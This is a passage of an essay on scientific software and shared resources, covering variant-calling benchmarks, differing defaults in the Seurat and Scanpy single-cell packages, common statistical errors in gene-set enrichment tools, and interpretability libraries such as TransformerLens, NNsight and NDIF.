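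A public truth set removes some of this freedom, because authors can't choose the answers. They can still choose which genome, regions and competitors to report. Companies with products to sell also help build the shared resources. Employees of PacBio, 10x Genomics and Google co-wrote the version 4.2.1 paper, and their companies' data or software went into the truth set. Their expertise is hard to replace, and the checks against Sanger sequencing limit the harm any bias could do, but the truth set is not fully independent of these companies.

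Mallona and colleagues discuss two main remedies. Researchers who did not develop any of the methods can run the comparison, or the developers can preregister it by publishing their choice of datasets, settings and scores before they see the results. Neutral comparisons still go out of date, however. A paper that compares the 2022 versions of five callers is of limited use to someone choosing among the 2026 versions.

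### Benchmarks that keep running

NCBench, a public benchmark from two German genomics networks, is meant to address this by continuing to accept new results. Hanssen, Gabernet and colleagues (2024) built it entirely on free services. A developer downloads one of the standard sets of reads, runs a variant caller on it and checks the result herself. She then uploads her list of variants to Zenodo, a public research archive, and proposes adding it to NCBench on GitHub. An automated system scores the list and produces a report that she and a reviewer can inspect. Once a maintainer accepts the proposal, the results appear on the public website.

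The system reruns the whole evaluation whenever someone changes the code or adds a list, so a correction to the scoring applies to every entry. By the time of the paper, NCBench had more than 40 entries on three datasets. It reports scores separately for positions with few, moderate and many reads, because a caller that does well with many reads may do badly with few. It also checks for mistakes shared by entries with the same caller or aligner, which helps developers find the cause.

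With this design, researchers don't have to rebuild the same comparison for each new paper, and selective reporting is easier to spot. But NCBench scores lists of variants and does not run the callers itself. An entry from an old version of a caller therefore stays out of date until someone submits a new one, and readers have to trust the contributor's account of how they made the list. The answers are also public, so NCBench can't prevent contributors from tuning their callers to them.

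Someone also has to decide what a benchmark includes, and Mallona and colleagues note that benchmark governance has received little attention. A single person in charge can act quickly but may keep out rivals or unwelcome datasets. A council of contributors shares power but needs a way to settle disputes. Continuous benchmarks also conflict with preregistration, because they are meant to add better data and scores as people learn more. Numbered releases would help, because authors could commit in advance to a particular version.

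Each round of CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, uses new proteins whose shapes are not yet public. The organisers also check whether higher scores might just mean that the new proteins were easier. A variant-calling benchmark could work the same way. Hansen and colleagues report that a complete genome now takes much less work to assemble than HG002's did, so a consortium could sequence several new people, of more varied ancestry, and withhold their genomes until the entries are in.

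## Seurat and Scanpy: the same analysis with different defaults

Ordinary RNA-seq mixes the RNA of many cells and measures an average. Single-cell RNA sequencing labels each molecule with a code for the cell it came from, which gives a table of counts for every gene in every cell. Researchers use these tables to work out which cell types a tissue contains and which genes distinguish them.

Most of them use one of two free packages, Seurat (released in 2015, for R) or Scanpy (2017, for Python). *Python for gene expression* observes that Scanpy basically follows Seurat's sequence of steps:

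1. **Filter** out poor-quality cells and genes that hardly any cell expresses.
2. **Normalise** the counts, by dividing each by the cell's total, multiplying by 10,000 and taking a logarithm.
3. **Choose variable genes**, those that differ most between cells.
4. **Reduce dimensions.** Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces thousands of gene values with perhaps 50 summary numbers per cell, each a weighted mix of genes.
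5. **Cluster.** The program links cells with similar summary numbers and groups the ones that are densely linked.
6. **Find marker genes**, whose expression in one cluster differs from that in all the other cells.

People often choose between Seurat and Scanpy based on which programming language they prefer. That would be harmless if the two packages gave the same results, as many users assume. Rich, Moses and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2024 preprint, *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, by running Seurat 5.0.2 and Scanpy 1.9.5 on the same table of about 10,000 human blood cells. They first used the default settings. Then they matched the settings as far as the packages allowed, and also gave both packages identical data before each step so that early differences could not carry over.

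| Step | Measure | Defaults | Matched settings and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Overlap of cells and genes | Identical | Identical |
| Variable genes | Jaccard index | 0.22 | Identical |
| Links between cells | Median Jaccard index of a cell's neighbours | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Clusters | Adjusted Rand index | 0.53 | 0.85 or identical, depending on the algorithm |
| Significant marker genes | Jaccard index | 0.62 | 0.99 |

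The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same cells agree. It counts the pairs of cells that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

### Where the analyses parted

Both packages normalised the same data identically, so their results first differed in the selection of variable genes. Genes with high average expression also tend to vary more, and the packages correct for this differently. Scanpy sorts genes into bins with similar average expression and compares each gene with the others in its bin. Seurat fits a curve that predicts a gene's variance from its average expression, then looks for genes whose variance exceeds the prediction. By default, Seurat selects the top 2,000 genes, while Scanpy selects every gene that passes certain cutoffs. The lists can therefore differ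 in length, which by itself lowers the Jaccard index.

Each package also offers the other's method. Scanpy's default is called "seurat" because it reproduces a method from Seurat's 2015 paper. Seurat now uses a later method by default, while Scanpy has kept the old one.

In *Do Seurat and Scanpy give consistent PCA results?*, Moses (2023) had already traced another difference between the packages to a single number. Both packages analyzed data from 1,185 spots of mouse brain tissue using the same list of variable genes, but their PCA results differed, especially for the components that explained less of the variation. Before PCA, both packages rescale each gene so that its values are in standard deviations from the mean. Seurat then reduces any value above 10 to 10, to limit the influence of genes that very few cells express, while Scanpy leaves such values unchanged. When Moses turned off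 Seurat's limit, the results almost matched. Moses could not find any explanation of why the limit was 10.

In the blood-cell data, Rich and colleagues also found that Scanpy's standard workflow adjusted for each cell's total count and its share of mitochondrial genes, and Seurat's did not. They call this a default, but it is a default only of the usual workflow. In Scanpy, the user has to run the adjustment as a separate function, which makes it even harder to spot in a list of settings.

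Some differences remained after every attempt to align the packages. Seurat links two cells if they have enough neighbours in common, while Scanpy links them if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. With default settings, a typical cell had about twice as many links in Seurat as in Scanpy. The packages also use separately written versions of the Louvain clustering algorithm. Even with the same settings and links, agreement between their clusters, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.85. Chance explains little of this difference, since rerunning Louvain with a different random seed gave 0.96. Both packages run a newer algorithm, Leiden, with the same underlying code, and it produced identical clusters in both.

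The two-dimensional maps of cells that appear in many papers, made with a method called UMAP, are even less stable. When Rich and colleagues changed only the random seed, the median overlap between a cell's neighbours on the two maps was 0.41 in Seurat and 0.47 in Scanpy. Between a Seurat map and a Scanpy map, it was 0.21. Small gaps and adjacencies on these maps therefore deserve little weight.

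### Ties, corrections and filters

With default settings, Seurat reported about 50% more significant marker genes than Scanpy. This difference in length alone limits the Jaccard index of the two lists to at most 0.67. The observed index was 0.62, so about 96% of Scanpy's genes (calculated from these rounded figures) were also on Seurat's list. The lists differed mainly because Seurat reported more genes.

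Much of this comes from the treatment of ties. Rich and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test in both packages. It ranks all the cells by their expression of a gene and checks whether the cells in one cluster rank unusually high or low. Many cells have a count of zero for any given gene, so they tie. The variance of the rank sum, if the cluster is really no different, is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{12}\left[(N+1) - \frac{\sum_k (t_k^3 - t_k)}{N(N-1)}\right]$$

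where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cells inside and outside the cluster, $N$ is the total, and $t_k$ is the number of cells that share the $k$-th tied value. Seurat always includes the sum over ties. Scanpy leaves it out unless the user asks for it.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 cells have a count of zero and the other 100 all have different values. The correction reduces the standard deviation to 52% of its uncorrected value. A gene that scores 2 standard deviations without the correction (P = 0.046) scores 3.8 with it (P of about 0.0001). A researcher who tests thousands of genes would probably discard the first result and might well keep the second.

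The packages also adjust P values differently for the number of tests. Seurat uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests. Scanpy uses the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false positives among the reported genes. The less strict method should have given Scanpy the longer list, but tie correction had a larger effect. Before testing, Seurat also drops genes that change little or that few cells express, while Scanpy needs a separate function to filter them.

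Applying Seurat's choices in Scanpy raised the overlap from 0.62 to 0.73, and using the same clusters raised it to 0.99. But when Rich and colleagues applied Scanpy's choices in Seurat, the overlap fell to 0.38, because Seurat has no setting that turns off tie correction.

Even this comparison probably understates how much the results differ when users keep the defaults, because Scanpy's documentation lists a t-test rather than the Wilcoxon test as the default for finding markers.

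### Compared with throwing data away

To put overlaps of 0.62 and 0.22 in context, Rich and colleagues discarded random portions of the data, repeated the analysis in the same package, and compared the results with those from the full data. For most steps, switching packages changed the results as much as discarding more than 95% of the reads or roughly four-fifths of the cells.

The result could mean that the choice of package matters a great deal, or that laboratories often pay for more reads than these analyses need. Rich and colleagues accept that they can't tell which from their data, so the result doesn't show that choosing the wrong package wastes 95% of an experiment. Sequencing costs up to about $5 per million reads, so it is also worth checking whether laboratories are buying more reads than they need.

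The 5% figure also depends on the dataset and the filtering. On a smaller dataset with about a fifth as many reads, the equivalent share was 10–25%. When the team discarded reads, they also adjusted the filtering thresholds to keep the remaining cells and genes as close as possible to the original ones. That is a fair way to analyse data with few reads, but it makes discarding reads look less harmful than it would be for someone without the full dataset for comparison.

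### Two formulas for fold change

None of the differences described so far proves that either package is wrong. Both methods for choosing variable genes are reasonable, and the true cell types in this blood sample are unknown. Leaving out the tie correction is harder to defend, because it makes the test too conservative when there are many ties. Rich and colleagues describe another part of Scanpy, its log fold change calculation, as a plain error.

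In a made-up example, a gene has normalised values of 0 and 8 in one cluster of two cells, and 4 and 4 in another, before the logarithm is taken. Seurat averages these values, gets 4 for both clusters, and reports no change. Scanpy instead averages the logarithms, stored as ln(1 + value), so the first cluster's average is (ln 1 + ln 9)/2, or ln 3. Scanpy then undoes the logarithm and subtracts 1, which gives 2. The second cluster still gives 4, so the gene appears to be half as active in the first cluster.

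Averaging logarithms can make sense for data that follow a log-normal distribution, but Scanpy's developers have written that single-cell data don't follow one. Subtracting 1 afterwards also doesn't properly undo the earlier addition of 1. The effect is usually small because cells in the same cluster tend to be similar. Across the whole dataset, the two packages' fold changes agreed closely.

For 4,109 of 135,185 combinations of gene and cluster, however, Scanpy gave a log fold change near 30 or −30, about a billionfold difference, while Seurat gave a value near 0. This happens when a gene is absent from one of the groups, so the true ratio would be zero or infinite. Both programs avoid this by adding a small constant to each average. Scanpy adds one billionth, and Seurat 5 adds 1 divided by the number of cells in the group. In one example from Rich and colleagues, a gene is absent from a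 small cluster and has an average of 1 elsewhere. Scanpy gives −29.9 and Seurat gives −6.6. Both values mostly reflect the constant, so the choice of constant partly determines how genes rank by fold change.

### New versions, new results

Seurat 4 added a constant of 1, which would give −1 for the same gene. The Satija Lab, which develops Seurat, tells users in *Changes in Seurat v5* to expect higher fold changes in version 5 and warns that they may be less stable for genes with very low expression in one group. The developers thanked two laboratories for feedback on this, including Lior Pachter's, which produced the Rich study. Version 5.0.2 already had the new formula, so the criticism must have reached them before the preprint came out.

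Seurat's default filters changed as well. Version 4 kept a marker only if at least 10% of the cells in one of the groups expressed it and its log fold change was at least 0.25, a difference in expression of about 19%. Version 5 lowered these limits to 1% of cells and a log fold change of 0.1, or a difference of about 7%. The change from version 3 to version 4 was easier to miss because the cutoff stayed at 0.25 while Seurat switched from natural logarithms, where 0.25 means a 28% difference, to base 2.

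The software that produces the table of counts also affects the results. Cell Ranger, from 10x Genomics, is a common choice. Version 7 began to include reads from introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA, unless the user opts out. Rich and colleagues found considerable differences between versions 6 and 7 at every later step.

An author who writes only "we used Seurat with default settings" has therefore left out several decisions that affect the gene list. Adding the version number supplies most of the missing information, provided that the old version still runs. Rich and colleagues needed a good deal of trial and error to get Scanpy 1.4.6 running. Its function for linking cells seemed to require version 0.5.0 or later of another package, while its UMAP function seemed to require version 0.4.6 or earlier of the same package.

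Scanpy's developers have been slower to change the fold-change formula. A user reported the discrepancy with Seurat in October 2019. More than three years later, maflot (2023) asked on the forum for Scanpy and related packages whether anyone would address it. In April 2026, the Scanpy developer ilan-gold proposed code (*feat*, 2026) that would let users convert the values back from logarithms before averaging, as Seurat does.

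The larger changes will come in version 2. A preview of its settings combines the Wilcoxon test, tie correction and the other way of averaging. The default method for choosing variable genes will also change, according to Scanpy's documentation. Users can already switch to the new behaviour through a "preset", which controls many functions at once, but the old preset is still the default. This helps people who need to repeat an old analysis, but it also gives new users a calculation with a problem that has been known since 2019.

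Other recent changes should bring the packages closer together. According to Scanpy's *Release notes*, version 1.12, from January 2026, deprecated Louvain clustering and added an option to link cells by the overlap of their neighbours, much as Seurat does. It also added a warning that Scanpy's marker function is not appropriate for most uses.

### Formats, tutorials and switching

A researcher could guard against all this by running both packages, but few have much reason to learn a second one. Both projects provide tutorials on the same data, so a beginner can complete the whole analysis in either language without seeing the other package's result. One exception is *Comparison of HVGs*, a lesson from the Swedish bioinformatics service NBIS that compares the variable genes chosen by Seurat, Scanpy and a Bioconductor package.

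Data formats make switching harder. Tekman and colleagues describe how single-cell packages in R developed their own formats, including Seurat's and the SingleCellExperiment class that Bioconductor promotes. Many new tools accepted only one of these formats, so researchers could not reliably process data from one suite in another and had to pick one. Scanpy uses a Python format called AnnData, which other developers have built on. scverse's *Packages maintained by core team* lists scvi-tools, a library of machine-learning models that uses AnnData, and Scirpy, which analyses immune-cell receptors and works with Scanpy. Someone who needs one of these packages has a good reason to use Scanpy whatever its defaults.

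Formats also change within a package. The Satija Lab designed Seurat 5 to run existing code, but Rich and colleagues report that its new data structure broke some users' scripts and that the fixes users wrote for one another were not part of the package.

Moving data between the packages is now fairly easy at the start of an analysis. Both can read the same count files, and Moses ran Scanpy from within R through a package that connects R and Python. But a Seurat user who moves her counts to Scanpy gets Scanpy's default variable gene selection and tests unless she changes the settings, and for some steps no Scanpy setting will match Seurat.

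Rich and colleagues suggest that different packages could share the code that does the calculations, as Seurat and Scanpy already do for Leiden clustering. They also want developers to justify defaults that differ from those of other popular tools. The team behind Voyager, a package for analysing gene expression across a tissue, is trying an approach that takes less work. Moses describes how collaborators are writing a Python version of the original R package, along with "compatibility tests" that check whether the two give the same results for core functions. Early on, the two versions gave different PCA results because one divided by $n-1$ when calculating a variance and the other by $n$. The team doesn't expect the versions to match everywhere, since some statistical tools exist only in R and some deep-learning tools only in Python.

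## Gene-set enrichment: easy tools and a widespread statistical error

A biologist can't learn much from a list of several hundred genes alone, so the usual next step is enrichment analysis, which checks whether the list contains more members of a known group of genes than chance would predict. If a drug changed the activity of 40 of the 60 genes that cells use to copy their DNA, it probably affects cell division. About 10,000 articles a year mention this kind of analysis in their titles or abstracts, according to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026).

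The groups come from public databases. The Gene Ontology (GO) assigns genes to standard terms such as "ion transport". KEGG and Reactome collect pathways, which are sets of genes that work together on some process. Here, "pathway" refers to any of these groups.

The simplest method is over-representation analysis. Besides the changed genes and the pathways, it needs a background list of all the genes that could have turned out to be changed. If the background has $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to the pathway and $n$ changed, the probability of an overlap of at least $k$ genes by chance is

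$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the same as drawing $n$ balls from an urn of $N$, of which $K$ are red, and asking how often at least $k$ of the drawn balls are red. The average overlap is $nK/N$.

A program repeats the test for hundreds or thousands of pathways, so some will look significant by chance. When Bora and colleagues tested random lists of genes, an average of 10.4 Reactome pathways had P values below 0.01. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the average to 0.02.

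### How the wrong background creates a result

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the background is wrong. Wijesooriya and colleagues showed this with RNA-seq data from liver cells grown in high glucose. Of 39,297 known human genes, only 15,635 had enough reads to count as detected, and 3,472 of those had changed. An undetected gene could not appear among the changed ones, so the background should be the 15,635 detected genes.

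Take an invented pathway of 200 genes, all of them detected, of which 44 changed.

| Background | Genes | Share that changed | Expected overlap | Apparent enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected genes | 15,635 | 22.2% | 44.4 | None |
| All known genes | 39,297 | 8.8% | 17.7 | 2.5-fold |

The pathway changed exactly as much as everything else when compared with the right background. Using the wrong background gives a probability of less than 1 in 10 million for such a large overlap, which would still be significant after correction for thousands of tests.

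The size of the error depends on how much of the pathway the cells use. If the pathway had another 300 genes that were not detected, the expected overlap against all known genes would also be about 44, and the error would disappear. So the error mainly inflates results for pathways that are active in the tissue anyway, which makes the false results look sensible.

*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes a study of obesity and ageing in the human liver in which the researchers supported their findings with processes that would be expected from almost any list of liver genes compared with the whole genome. In another study, of muscle after bed rest, the gene list came from about 40,000 uncorrected tests. Enrichment analysis found metabolic pathways already known to change in unused muscle, and the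 researchers took this as a sign that the list was accurate.

Wijesooriya and colleagues repeated their comparison on seven datasets. The pathways found with the wrong background and those found with the right one had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44. In Bora's example, which used leukaemia cells, the right background gave 207 significant pathways and the wrong one added 601. Nobody knows which pathways changed in these cells, so counting the 601 as false positives assumes that the recommended method is correct. Bora's simulations are more direct evidence because they used random gene lists, which have no real enrichment. With the wrong background, some pathways were significant in all 100 simulations, including ones related to cancer.

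Not every expert accepts the rule. In *Most enriched pathway is not expressed when modifying universe parameter*, a post on Bioconductor's help site, adrip asked why the top pathway changed from "response to bacterium" to "leukocyte chemotaxis" when the background grew from about 18,000 genes to 56,000. James MacDonald, an experienced contributor, replied that he mostly uses the unfiltered list because, at the outset, the experiment could have detected any of those genes. He also gave the opposing argument, that the background should include only genes that could be detected, just as you can only draw balls that are in the urn. That argument seems stronger for a single tissue, where many genes are switched off and nobody would expect to detect them.

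An enrichment test can fail even with a sensible background if the genes were not chosen independently. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that each reduce the activity of many genes, and researchers often test the predicted targets of a group of microRNAs for enrichment. Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015), in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, picked 39 microRNAs at random a million times. The usual formula predicts about 209 targets involved in ion transport, but the random sets averaged 250, so a typical random set would get a P value of about 6 in 10 million. When the team compared published microRNA lists with random ones, GO terms remained significant in only 5 of 22 human studies and none of 7 mouse studies. Random inputs are an easy way to check this kind of method, and would also suit automatic labels for SAE features.

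### The 2022 survey

To find out how common these mistakes are, Wijesooriya and colleagues searched for open-access articles from 2019 that mentioned enrichment analysis or a similar term. They randomly sampled 200 of the 2,941 articles they found and dropped 14 that contained no enrichment analysis. The remaining 186 articles contained 235 analyses.

Of the 197 analyses that needed a background list, 8 (4%) described an appropriate one. Most of the others did not specify their list, so some may have used an appropriate one. Among the analyses with a statistical test, 54% reported correcting for multiple tests. Only 29% gave the software version, and only 3 of the 47 that used scripts linked to the code. Of all 235 analyses, 15% had no major problem.

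The team then screened another 1,300 articles and scored every analysis, adding points for good practices and subtracting points for bad ones. The scores were almost uncorrelated with the journal's rank (a correlation of 0.058, or about 0.3% of the variation) and with how often other papers cited the article (0.02). Peer review at the higher-ranked journals in the sample apparently did little to catch the problem.

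That sample was limited to open-access articles with the search terms in their abstracts, and many came from lower-ranked journals. Wijesooriya and colleagues expect specialist genomics journals to do better, because their editors and reviewers know more about the method. Nobody double-checked the larger batch, and the score penalizes a missing version number as much as a missing correction for multiple tests. The survey is good evidence that readers usually can't tell whether an enrichment result is sound. It is weaker evidence about how many results are false, because it didn't establish how many papers had reached wrong conclusions.

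### Tools that accept a pasted list

Many people leave out the background partly because the software doesn't require one. A typical web tool has a box for pasting gene names and returns a ranked table of pathways within seconds. If the user supplies no background, many tools use the whole genome.

Some popular tools did not let users enter a background gene list. In 2011, Timmons and colleagues complained to the makers of Ingenuity, a commercial program, and the company then let users upload a background. In 2015, the Gene Ontology's own website still had no such option, and DAVID, a widely used free tool, had the option but no clear guidance on why it mattered. Wijesooriya and colleagues cited Enrichr, another popular website, as a tool designed to work without a background. Enrichr has since added the option, but its R package got it only in February 2025, according to release notes on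 R-universe (2025). According to the package manual (Jawaid, *Package 'enrichR'*), the default is no background, and using one is a little slower.

Functional class scoring, used by the popular program GSEA, is a more careful method. It ranks all the detected genes by how much they changed and tests whether a pathway's genes cluster near the top or bottom. The user doesn't have to choose a cutoff for "changed", and the data already contain the right background, but she has to install software and prepare a file of perhaps 20,000 genes.

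Convenience seems to matter a lot in which enrichment tools researchers use. Xie, Jauhari and Mora (2021), in *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software*, collected 503 papers on enrichment methods, tools and reviews. Most of the tools were written for R, but web platforms had the most citations, followed by stand-alone applications. Few of the most popular tools had performed best in independent comparisons. Those comparisons were small and often contradicted one another because the field has no accepted ground truth, so they don't prove that researchers are choosing badly. GSEA is also the most cited method, so ease of use can't fully explain popularity.

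Articles that used GSEA scored better in the 2022 survey. This fits the idea that an easy interface causes misuse, but people who can use GSEA may also know more statistics. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving similar users the same tool with and without a required background field.

### Two faults in clusterProfiler

A tool can calculate enrichment incorrectly even when the user supplies the right background. In *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) investigated clusterProfiler, a popular Bioconductor package, after a doctoral student in their department got puzzling results from it.

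The first fault was that clusterProfiler dropped any gene that belonged to no pathway in the chosen database, even if the user had listed it in the background. Suppose that 10,000 of the 15,635 detected genes in the earlier example belong to some pathway, along with 2,800 of the 3,472 changed genes. The number of changed genes expected by chance in a 200-gene pathway then rises from 44 to 56, so a pathway with 56 changed genes no longer looks enriched. This error hides real results, unlike a whole-genome background, which creates false ones. Correcting it increased the number of significant pathways by 31% to 94% in most of the datasets the team tested. The effect was largest for small databases such as KEGG, because they leave out more genes.

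The second fault was in the correction for multiple tests. clusterProfiler didn't count pathways that had no genes in common with the user's list. If 400 of 1,000 pathways had no overlap, it would correct for only 600 tests and report too many pathways as significant. The effect was small for lists of 2,000 genes but larger for lists of fewer than 500, and in extreme cases about half the significant results changed.

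In simulated data with known answers, fixing both faults improved precision by 9.7% but reduced recall by 11.7%. Switching to a functional class scoring program helped more, because its precision was similar and its recall was much better than that of any version of over-representation analysis.

Many other tools had the same faults. Ziemann and colleagues checked 15, and only four (PANTHER, STRING, ShinyGO and an R function called fora) handled both the background and the correction properly. Several of the others were also Bioconductor packages. Bioconductor's technical review missed these faults, which is unsurprising because it had no item on statistical validity.

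Users had noticed the first fault years earlier. In one thread on the help site, lindseypieper-22053 asked why a background of 2,863 genes had become 1,511 in *clusterProfiler*. According to a change log from Bioconductor (2026), the maintainers added an option to keep all the genes in May 2023, fixed a bug in it a year later, and in June 2024 began reporting how strongly each pathway was enriched. But the option was off by default, and the official documentation still didn't mention it in October 2024, so users who didn't already know about the problem were unlikely to find the solution.

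### Out-of-date pathways

The databases change as biologists learn the functions of more genes, and a tool that doesn't update its copy misses the newer knowledge. Wadi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) found in *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* that outdated tools recovered only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources identified.

*GOATOOLS* compared DAVID versions 6.7 and 6.8 on the same groups of genes and found that this one update raised the number of significant GO terms from 390 to 1,617. In a similar test, *FunSet* analysed one list of cancer genes with GO data from 2013 and from 2018. The newer data added 364 significant terms and removed 64, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.38 between the two sets of results. A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, but readers can't interpret the difference between two papers' results without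 knowing the date of the database each one used.

Some tools still use very old data. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* (Schuster de Oliveira, Giron dos Santos and Feltes, 2026) includes a table of current software that lists the last database update as 2017 for BiNGO, 2012 for CePa and 2010 for PathNet. All three programs had been updated since then, so a recent version of a tool can still use old data. DAVID and several other major tools had data from 2025 or 2026.

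Replacing the old version completely, however, can make earlier analyses impossible to rerun. More than 10,000 publications used DAVID 6.8, which went offline in 2022, and Bora and colleagues regard the analyses in those publications as irreproducible. They recommend tools that people can archive in a container, such as ShinyGO, so that new studies can use current data and old ones can still be rerun.

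### Advice and required inputs

The 2026 guidance is clear and mostly consistent. Bora and colleagues advise RNA-seq users to limit the background to genes with enough reads, for example an average of 10 per sample. They also recommend testing genes that became more active separately from those that became less active, and reporting the tool and database versions. They supply an AI prompt for checking a methods section. Schuster de Oliveira and colleagues accept the whole genome when no sensible background exists, such as for a gene list pooled from different tissues, but want authors to say so. The National Cancer Institute's *Introduction to Gene Ontology and Pathway Analysis* teaches beginners why the choice of background matters.

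Much of this advice is old, though. Timmons and colleagues published their warning four years before the articles in the survey appeared, and others had warned of the problem earlier. No comparable survey has covered later articles, so it is unclear whether practice has improved. Mark Ziemann co-wrote the survey, the clusterProfiler study and the list of ten mistakes, so a count by other researchers would be especially useful.

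Ziemann and colleagues want enrichment tools to require users to provide a background gene list. *paraORA*, a new program for running many enrichment analyses quickly, already does this. A required field makes researchers think about the background before they have any results, whereas a reporting rule like MIAME takes effect when they write up their results. Users could still get around the requirement by pasting in the whole genome.

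A program that already has the data can supply the background itself. GeneSurfer displays gene activity across slices of tissue, often for only about 500 measured genes. *GeneSurfer enables transcriptome-wide exploration and annotation of gene co-expression modules* explains that the program automatically sends all the measured genes as the background when it queries g:Profiler, an enrichment service. For these small datasets, it disables ToppGene, a service that can't accept a background from it. For single-cell data with more than 30,000 genes, however, GeneSurfer sends no background, although many of those genes may be inactive in the cells under study.

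## Interpretability's software and shared resources

Interpretability has a much shorter history of shared software than genomics. Its main libraries for language models date from 2022 or later, and most depend on a few people.

In 2020, when much interpretability work was on models that classify images, OpenAI built an early shared resource called *Microscope*, a website showing what each neuron responded to in several widely studied vision models. If a researcher wrote that a car detector in the model InceptionV1 was built from a wheel detector and a window detector, a reader could follow links to all three neurons and judge the claim. The links also made it clear which model the researcher meant, since InceptionV1 alone had five versions. Producing the pictures could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, so hosting them meant other groups didn't have to produce them again. OpenAI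 deliberately covered only a few models, much as biologists study a few species in depth.

Microscope offered ready-made pictures. Activation patching needs software that can also change a model's activations while it runs.

### TransformerLens and its maintainers

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool for studying circuits. Neel Nanda created it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the open-source tools frustrating. The TransformerLens project credits Garcon, an Anthropic tool, as the inspiration for its core features. Users can load a model, run a sentence through it and save every activation in a few lines of code. They can also attach functions called hooks, which edit or replace an activation during a run.

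Nanda later stepped away from the library, and Bryce Meyer took over. In 2025 Meyer sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months' pay and $3,000 for a mentee, with a full goal of $30,000. One commenter counted over 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nanda paid for the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported having full-time funding until the end of the year.

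In February 2026 Meyer needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had contributed since the previous autumn, became the primary maintainer. The handover worked, but the arrangement is fragile. Bioconductor struggled to replace one engineer even with a much larger grant.

Anyone can propose a change to TransformerLens on GitHub. TransformerLens' *Contributing* asks for automated tests and documentation with each new feature. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, developers can also publish support for a new type of model as a separate package, so the maintainers don't have to accept every addition.

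### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Most open language models run on transformers, a free library from the company Hugging Face. Its code uses different names for the same parts in each model family. For example, the list of layers is called `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Meta's Llama models. A script that reads the fifth layer of one will fail on the other.

TransformerLens originally rewrote every model in one uniform form, so that the same script worked on all of them. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this approach beautiful in theory, but in practice each new model family took a lot of work, support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could be a bug. TransformerLens' *Releases* describes version 2.9.0 as bringing several models closer to their original behaviour, including a fix for strange outputs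 from the Bloom family.

Some differences were deliberate. By default, TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights in ways that made analysis easier without changing its predictions. One of these adjustments centres the logits. A model converts the logit $z_i$ of each possible next word into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Subtracting the same number from every logit divides the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −2. The difference between the first two is 2 in both cases, so the logit differences in IOI studies are unaffected. But the raw logits in two papers could differ, with a 5 in one and a 2 in the other, even when the probabilities are the same.

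Another adjustment shifts the activations inside the model in a similar way. An SAE trained on shifted activations may work badly on unshifted ones. Version 3 of TransformerLens leaves all these adjustments off by default, which its migration guide describes as the biggest change in behaviour. A researcher who moves an old script to the new loading function has to add one line to reproduce the old values. As with Seurat and Scanpy, two people can study the same model with default settings and get different values.

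The alternative is to wrap the original code. NNsight, developed by a team at Northeastern University, runs Hugging Face's own version of a model and lets the researcher read or change values as the model computes them. This preserves the model's exact behaviour and works with new models quickly, but the researcher has to work with Hugging Face's names and adapt to any changes it makes. With pyvene, a library developed mostly by Stanford researchers, users describe the interventions they want and the library carries them out.

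In April 2026 TransformerLens also switched to wrapping. Version 3 needs only a short adapter for each type of model to map Hugging Face's names to the uniform ones. Version 3 launched with support for 48 types and about 9,000 models, while version 2 had started with roughly two dozen families. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

An adapter can contain mistakes, so contributors must run tests that compare its outputs with Hugging Face's. Tiny differences are normal because computers round numbers. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* reports that the largest difference is usually below 0.00005 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and treats 0.0001 or more as suspicious. To tell rounding from a bug, developers repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding differences shrink by a factor of about 100 million but a bug's effect stays about the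 same. Typical bugs include a missing scaling step or the wrong setting for how a model tracks word positions.

Both libraries now depend directly on Hugging Face's code. This removes rewriting models as a major source of errors, but one upstream change can now affect most of the field at once.

### Remote access to large models

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service for researchers who have no computer big enough to run the model they want to study. A researcher can develop an experiment on a small model on a laptop, then run it on a larger one on NDIF's machines by changing the model's name and adding `remote=True`. Many users share one loaded copy of a model, so nobody has to reserve a whole machine for a job that may take less than a second.

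Companies that sell access to closed models generally let customers see only inputs and outputs. NDIF lets researchers inspect and change the internal computations, but only in models whose weights are public. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives examples ranging from GPT-J-6B to Llama-3.1-405B, which is several thousand times the size of GPT-2 small. People who don't program can use some of these models through Workbench, a web application with a role similar to Galaxy's.

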